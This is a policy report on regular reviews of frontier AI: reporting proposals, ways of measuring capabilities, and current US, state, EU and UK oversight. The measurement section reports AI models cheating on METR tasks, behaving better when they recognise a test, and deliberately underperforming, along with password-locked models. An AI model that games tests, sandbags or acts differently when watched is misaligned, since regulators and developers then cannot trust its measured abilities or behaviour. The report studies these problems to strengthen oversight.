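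The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous AI work. Developers could add their own estimates of how many researchers' worth of work the AI does, but only as a supplement. This is sensible, given how unsure Anthropic's own staff are about how much AI speeds them up.

Developers would also report how much of the AI's output a person has checked, and whether people can step in before the company uses it. The people checking it must have few enough outputs to assess each one properly. Anthropic might struggle to meet this requirement, since its staff have had trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

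ARI gives three reasons for treating automated research differently:

- It can speed up progress in every other risk area, until capabilities outrun the cycle of standards and examinations. In the formula, *d* shrinks while *r* and *t* stay the same.
- Human oversight weakens as automation grows, so a reporting system is easiest to set up before anyone badly needs it.
- The filings would help to settle whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. Today most of the evidence is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

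The last of these should appeal even to sceptics who expect the loop to stall, because it would give the government the figures needed to confirm a stall.

The four-day rule looks weaker than the quarterly one. The four days start only when the company discovers a change, and if its agents improve slightly every week, the change in any one week might never be "material". ARI leaves the detailed definitions to the regulator. It would penalise developers for knowingly false filings, but not for truthful disclosures alone.

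### Who reviews, and what do they publish?

Government reviewers can compel answers and consult secret intelligence, but it is hard to recruit enough of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year. Private auditors could expand faster and might be more independent of the White House, but they have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit pay them.

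ARI would start with only government examiners because it thinks there isn't yet a healthy market of private auditors. Later, each developer could also choose an accredited private auditor for each risk area. Eventually, the government might choose a second auditor to take over much of its own checking. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and examination teams would rotate. The government would still do some examinations so that its staff keep the skill. ARI would model supervision of the auditors on the accounting oversight board that Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron's auditors had approved its accounts while earning large fees from it.

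Reviewers who see only a finished model can miss problems that are obvious in the training records. ARI would give examiners access to a developer's internal records and have them inspect its practices on a schedule. A safety incident or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to an extra examination.

Safety frameworks would be public, as would test results for released models. The quarterly filings would be confidential, except for summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and probably encourage franker answers, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether the regulator was doing its job. The regulator could publish more without exposing any company's methods, for instance by listing which examinations it completed on time and where the examiners disagreed.

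### What happens if the reviewers disagree or finish late?

Every review needs a default that determines whether work can continue while there is no verdict. If it can, a company can gain by overwhelming the reviewers with documents. Making the work wait can give reviewers a reason to delay, because delay protects them from blame. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

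ARI also sets different defaults for safeguard disputes and emergency orders. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they settled it. In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate stop to a model's training, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

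The dispute rule is more powerful than the emergency rule, and it could work as a pause. A regulator could stop a company by refusing to accept that a dispute is resolved, so the law would need to define a genuine dispute and set a deadline for resolving it. The emergency rule protects companies from this abuse by requiring proof of imminent harm, but that could be very difficult to prove for a model that nobody fully understands.

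The rules for approval should also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the case for requiring explicit approval is stronger before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

Under another default in ARI's plan, the whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces politicians to check whether the reviews have been worth the trouble, but oversight would also end if Congress were simply deadlocked in the ninth year.

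### What two treaties show about regular reviews

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of scheduled reviews working. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to halve their use of the main ones by about the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, with the help of expert panels. The panels couldn't change the limits themselves, but after their first reports, in 1989, it was hard to defend stopping at half. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and after another round of assessments they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries.

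The protocol's decision rules helped. If governments can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, and the change binds countries that voted against it. Industry engineers also sat on the technical panels. This gave companies some influence, but the engineers knew which substitutes worked.

Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been far less successful. The treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and those with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). A final document needs unanimous approval. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reported that the parties last adopted one in 2010. They failed to adopt one in 2015, 2022 and May 2026.

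The 2026 conference lasted four weeks and went through four drafts. It broke down mainly over a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The conference president then asked for at least a procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

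The treaty remains in force, and Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, still credits it with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites all year round without needing the conference's permission. A failed review leaves the treaty and the inspections in place, but it can't tighten either.

For AI, this suggests separating the technical assessment from the political bargaining and not letting any one country veto the result. But better procedure explains only part of the difference. Manufacturers could replace CFCs affordably, whereas the nuclear powers would have to give up weapons they think protect them. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, so even a well-designed review might not persuade the leading countries to restrain themselves.

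Neither timetable would suit AI. The ozone layer changes over decades, so reviewing it every four years is frequent enough. If AI capability kept doubling every four months, it would double 12 times in four years, increasing about 4,000-fold.

### How reviews go wrong

Delay is partly a political problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the politicians who must respond to AI with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A quarterly report is of little use to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. ARI proposes that Congress grant the powers in advance, so that the regulator can act on a finding without waiting for a new law.

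Political pressure can make a review too strict or too lenient. An administration that dislikes a company could block its models, and one that wants good economic news before an election could approve them too readily. ARI would tie decisions to criteria written into the law and let courts make the final decision on emergency orders. Sexton asks for decisions to be as transparent as is feasible, and for any decision to block or release a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible. These measures would help more against open interference than against private pressure on officials who hope for promotion.

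A review can also become a ritual that everyone attends but that changes nothing. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that countries still praised the treaty strongly at the 2026 conference but had been weak on following through. A regular AI review could easily go the same way, because most of its reports would probably be reassuring and officials would get used to that. The best protection is to agree beforehand on what action would follow each serious finding.

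ARI guards against one way that reviews could become a formality by requiring that the minimum standards never become less protective from one cycle to the next. The regulator could drop a technical rule if safety research made it unnecessary, but could not accept a smaller margin of safety. However, ARI doesn't specify how long a cycle should last, and the standards may still rise too slowly.

### Is it all regulatory capture?

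David Sacks claimed that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves before Amodei called for a slowdown. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In August 2026 he warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China accepted no such constraint, Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026).

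In September, Trump's former AI czar dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). After Amodei's proposals of 30 November, the former czar said that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

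Sacks is right that fixed costs favour big companies, and that the companies calling for rules stand to gain from badly written ones. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is some evidence for this, because it exempts startups and smaller companies. A business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices would also fall far below ARI's thresholds. A company that spends $100 million a year on training can probably afford to be examined.

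The exemptions create a safety problem because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, small models carry their own risks, especially if anyone can download and alter them. A more generous exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves more models unreviewed. The threshold could also hurt companies that might challenge the leaders, since they would take on the cost of examinations just as they caught up. ARI expects the number of covered developers to grow.

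Kahn answers Sacks by pointing to San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but frontier AI developers, unlike restaurants, need billion-dollar data centres to enter the market. The need for chips already limits the number of frontier developers far more than any audit would. Queues are a more serious concern, but mainly for a gate like Sexton's. Under ARI's plan, a developer with an adequate framework could keep working while examiners carried out their reviews.

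Product liability would work better alongside reviews than in place of them, because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. ARI would keep developers fully liable even if they passed an examination. This answers Sacks's objection to replacing liability with an approval process, but not his objection to having a regulator at all.

Companies can also capture a regulator slowly, after the law has passed. Their engineers will usually understand the models better than the examiners do, so the examiners depend on them for technical knowledge. Examiners may also hope to work for the companies later, at several times the salary. ARI would restrict such moves and let developers contribute to the standards but not write them. Those rules would have to withstand years of lobbying by the companies.

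## How well can reviewers measure what a model can do?

Reviewers who rely on a company's engineers to explain its models need their own way to measure what those models can do. The main measures are how long a task a model can complete, how it scores across many tests, how well it predicts text, and how much it speeds up AI research. All four show rapid progress, but the date when progress sped up depends on the measure.

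### How long a task can it complete?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it on the grounds that AI agents struggle with long sequences of actions more than with single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed.
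2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take someone new to the project two hours, though a regular member of staff might need less time. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. Agents also perform unevenly on tasks near their horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

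In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

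METR's estimate of how quickly models' time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

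A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't prove that capability is growing steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

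### One score from many tests

A single benchmark stops being informative once every good model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The statistical model behind it resembles the ones that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. A model with capability *C* should get this share of the marks on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

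score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates *C*, *D* and *a* together from the published results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

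Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. An undated Globaia dashboard puts the frontier at 174, so newer models may have raised it further. The ranking also depends on the subject. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone, which may matter more to anyone worried about automated AI research.

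The best score has risen by about 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before, according to Aigazine. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent rate, that range spans more than five months of progress, so a two-point lead means little. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not be general, because its benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

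### How well does it predict text?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, if a text reads "Careful, the kettle is hot", perplexity can measure how well a model that has read "Careful," predicts each token that follows.

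| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| hot | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to about 3.0. Dividing by the four tokens gives an average of 0.75, which is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 2.1, so the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

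Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's published measure and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. Abu-Fadel (2026) put GPT-4 at around 0.91 in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. News reports called these figures perplexity, but they must be log-perplexities, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.

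All the scores come from the same test, a set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one, but the new rate is based on less than a year of data.

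Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone uses the model. But companies can't yet compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their average log-perplexity per token. If a rival's model gave the kettle sentence the same overall probability but split it into six tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.5 instead of 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

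A smooth average can also hide a sudden change in a dangerous skill. Suppose breaking into a computer system takes 20 steps in a row, and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 99%. Its chance of completing the break-in then rises from 12% to 82%. The same improvement might barely affect log-perplexity, because very little of the test text is about breaking into computers. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that companies may not be testing for them.

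Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. ECI began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling at the same slow rate for almost two more years, so a regulator watching only perplexity would have missed the acceleration.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

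METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which measures progress but not what caused it, so METR still had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned as follows:

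1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2–3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4–9 times as productive.
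3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour accounts for half of algorithmic progress. If the share were 70%, that step would need an increase of only about 3–5 times. Staff reports are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the company's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's known difficulty in judging such gains.

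### When the tests are too easy

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

Adding longer tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. If the horizon is now a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about ten weeks in a year. Timing a person on a ten-week task takes ten weeks, and the horizon will grow by another half during that time.

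### When the model isn't doing its best

A weak result may only show that the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do. Drawing this out, which evaluators call elicitation, requires suitable prompts, tools and enough computing time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, also recommends separating what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. METR tries out its set-up on practice tasks first and checks afterwards whether the model had enough computing time. These steps catch obvious failures, but a better set-up found a month later could still show that the model can do more.

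Other models cheat on the tests. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating and evidently found a lot of it, but that doesn't show how well the model would have done without cheating.

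A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by PulseAugur, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill, because a model that recognises a skill test may still do its best. To reduce the problem, testers can make tests more like real use or suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had overstated how well it behaves.

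The biggest worry is that a model might deliberately underperform on tests, or that a company might train it to. A company might want a low score if a high one would bring stricter rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes keeping some benchmarks private, training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

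There is encouraging evidence that further training can reveal abilities a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that did badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A little training on good examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. But those models didn't resist the training, and the experimenters had good examples to use, which may not exist for tasks that no person can do well. There is less evidence that reviewers could catch a dishonest company. After a pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

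### When the best model is inside the company

Even perfect tests of public models would miss the models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and otherwise the same rate as before. Adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration visible. This may be why Epoch's public benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in August, while METR found one in the autumn.

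The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors see the results of tests on internal models. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access can change what reviewers conclude, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

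### What can the numbers support?

Comparing models over time is the best-supported kind of measurement, as long as reviewers use the same tests and put the same effort into testing each one. Even then, it is easier to tell which model is better than to tell how much better it is. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of heat. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in capability, and a large rise may reflect a small one.

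A score can also serve as a crude trigger, if the rule allows for error. Suppose a stricter rule applied once a model's time horizon passed 24 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is below that threshold, but the upper bound, 66 hours, is above it. Using the upper bound would sometimes restrict a model too early, and using the central estimate would sometimes restrict it too late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons take about nine months to grow from 12 to 66 hours. Wide error bars matter less if a false alarm leads only to closer testing than if it stops a company's work.

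Showing that a model is safe is much harder. The Frontier Model Forum describes one shortcut, which is to show that a model is less capable than one already judged safe. That can't clear a model that is more capable than all its predecessors, so testers have to check whether it lacks some skill an attacker would need, or run trials in which people attempt part of a simulated attack with and without its help. These trials give better evidence than a benchmark, but they take longer and cover only the dangers someone has thought of. They also provide little evidence about whether a model would act against its developer's wishes, which depends on its behaviour as well as its skill. METR had access to far more than a test score when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, and still found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research.

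## Which regular reviews exist today, and what can they stop?

METR could criticise Anthropic's February risk report, but it couldn't make the company act on the criticism. Most reviewers of frontier models today are in the same position. In the United States, they rely on agreements that a company can leave, or on state laws that mainly require companies to write and publish safety plans. The European Union can order a model off its market, but it can't stop a company from training one in the United States.

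### Federal testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed, and CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

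The tests have no fixed schedule because their timing depends on when companies release models. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can warn the company in time for a fix, but it can't delay the release.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a second arrangement. Companies would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep the resulting framework secret. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

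On 3 and 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* describes a classified threshold for deciding which models the framework covers. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### Is this licensing without published rules?

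The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". De Mooy adds that an executive order could not create such a requirement without a law authorizing it. But an October analysis in Lawfare, which covers national-security law, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The companies have good reason to treat the review as compulsory. Within weeks of the order, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's best models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks at the government's request. De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them.

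An unwritten licence is harder for a company to challenge than a written one. A company refused a formal licence can usually see the grounds and appeal, but one that has "volunteered" for a review has no official refusal to contest. Customers suffer too. Banks, universities and hospitals that had built services on Anthropic's models discovered that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning.

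De Mooy would judge the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. What brings a model under review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who gets early access to the model, and on what criteria? About 100 organisations have it, and the government has not published how it chose them.
4. How can a developer challenge a decision?
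5. What will the public learn, and when?

There are serious arguments for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone make one. Companies could train their models to pass a published test, or use a precise public threshold to stay just below it. They may also be franker in private filings, such as those ARI proposes.

De Mooy accepts much of this and would let the test methods stay classified. De Mooy compares this to export controls on encryption, where for decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

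Security is a strong reason to keep the contents of the tests secret, but a weak one for keeping nearly everything else secret. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a review took 26 days and ended in approval. If the outcome is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether officials are treating a favoured company more gently than its rivals.

The threshold is harder to define for AI than for encryption, where anyone can check the length of a key. Experts can disagree about whether a model is able to automate a cyberattack. De Mooy admits that a threshold based on training compute would be easy to get around, because a company can keep a run just under the limit and then add capability with cheap further training. Officials would therefore need some discretion to include models that fall below a published limit, though they could still name the kinds of capability that concern them.

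De Mooy wants companies to be free to release a model once the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a similar deadline in an OpenAI proposal would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to meet it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord applies to today's frontier models, because "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

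- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

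The two-page accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

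The board committees have a softer deadline. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadlines are in an odd order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to audit. The auditors could help write the standards during that month, but they would then be auditing their own work.

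The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

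The accord gives outsiders no power to stop anything. But a company's board can stop a training run, and the accord should at least make sure that board members hear about serious problems, though they are also responsible for the company's profits.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws are very similar, partly because New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to bring it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

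Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must update the framework every year and report on new models when it deploys them. Companies choose their own methods but must then follow them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are hard to break.

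The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, which most other reviews don't cover. California's large developers send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois will start collecting quarterly risk summaries in 2028, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). But companies write these summaries themselves, and state officials don't test the models.

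Developers must report incidents to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. KPMG notes that both states shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Khan complains that the existing American arrangements use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so a company may have to describe one incident in several ways.

Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes how the results will reach the public:

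1. The auditor gives the company a full report.
2. The company removes whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.
3. It sends this redacted version to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.
4. It publishes a summary and the redacted report on its website, and describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can.
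5. It keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five more years.

The third step is the weak one because no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, so officials may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified. Khan raises another problem with audits of this kind. They test whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass every year.

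None of the three laws gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model. Illinois forbids a company to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee, but filing isn't the same as getting approval. The main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have been much tougher. It included annual audits and fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that compute cost $100 million, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

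The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. That is a good defence if legislators use the evidence. California has made a start by recently passing SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November a state report recommended shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

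### The European Union and Britain

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation. The European Union's AI Act is based on a similar idea but has much stronger enforcement.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce any systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

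A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. They also reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. The reports are confidential, though companies publish summaries where the public needs them. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

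A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it launches a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined $900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

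These powers are only a few months old and mostly concern the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests models before and after release, with the developers' consent, and publishes some of its results and broader reports on trends. The companies cooperate partly because it has skilled staff and can draw on the government's knowledge of security threats. It can advise a company to delay a release, but the company can ignore the advice.

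### Two international panels

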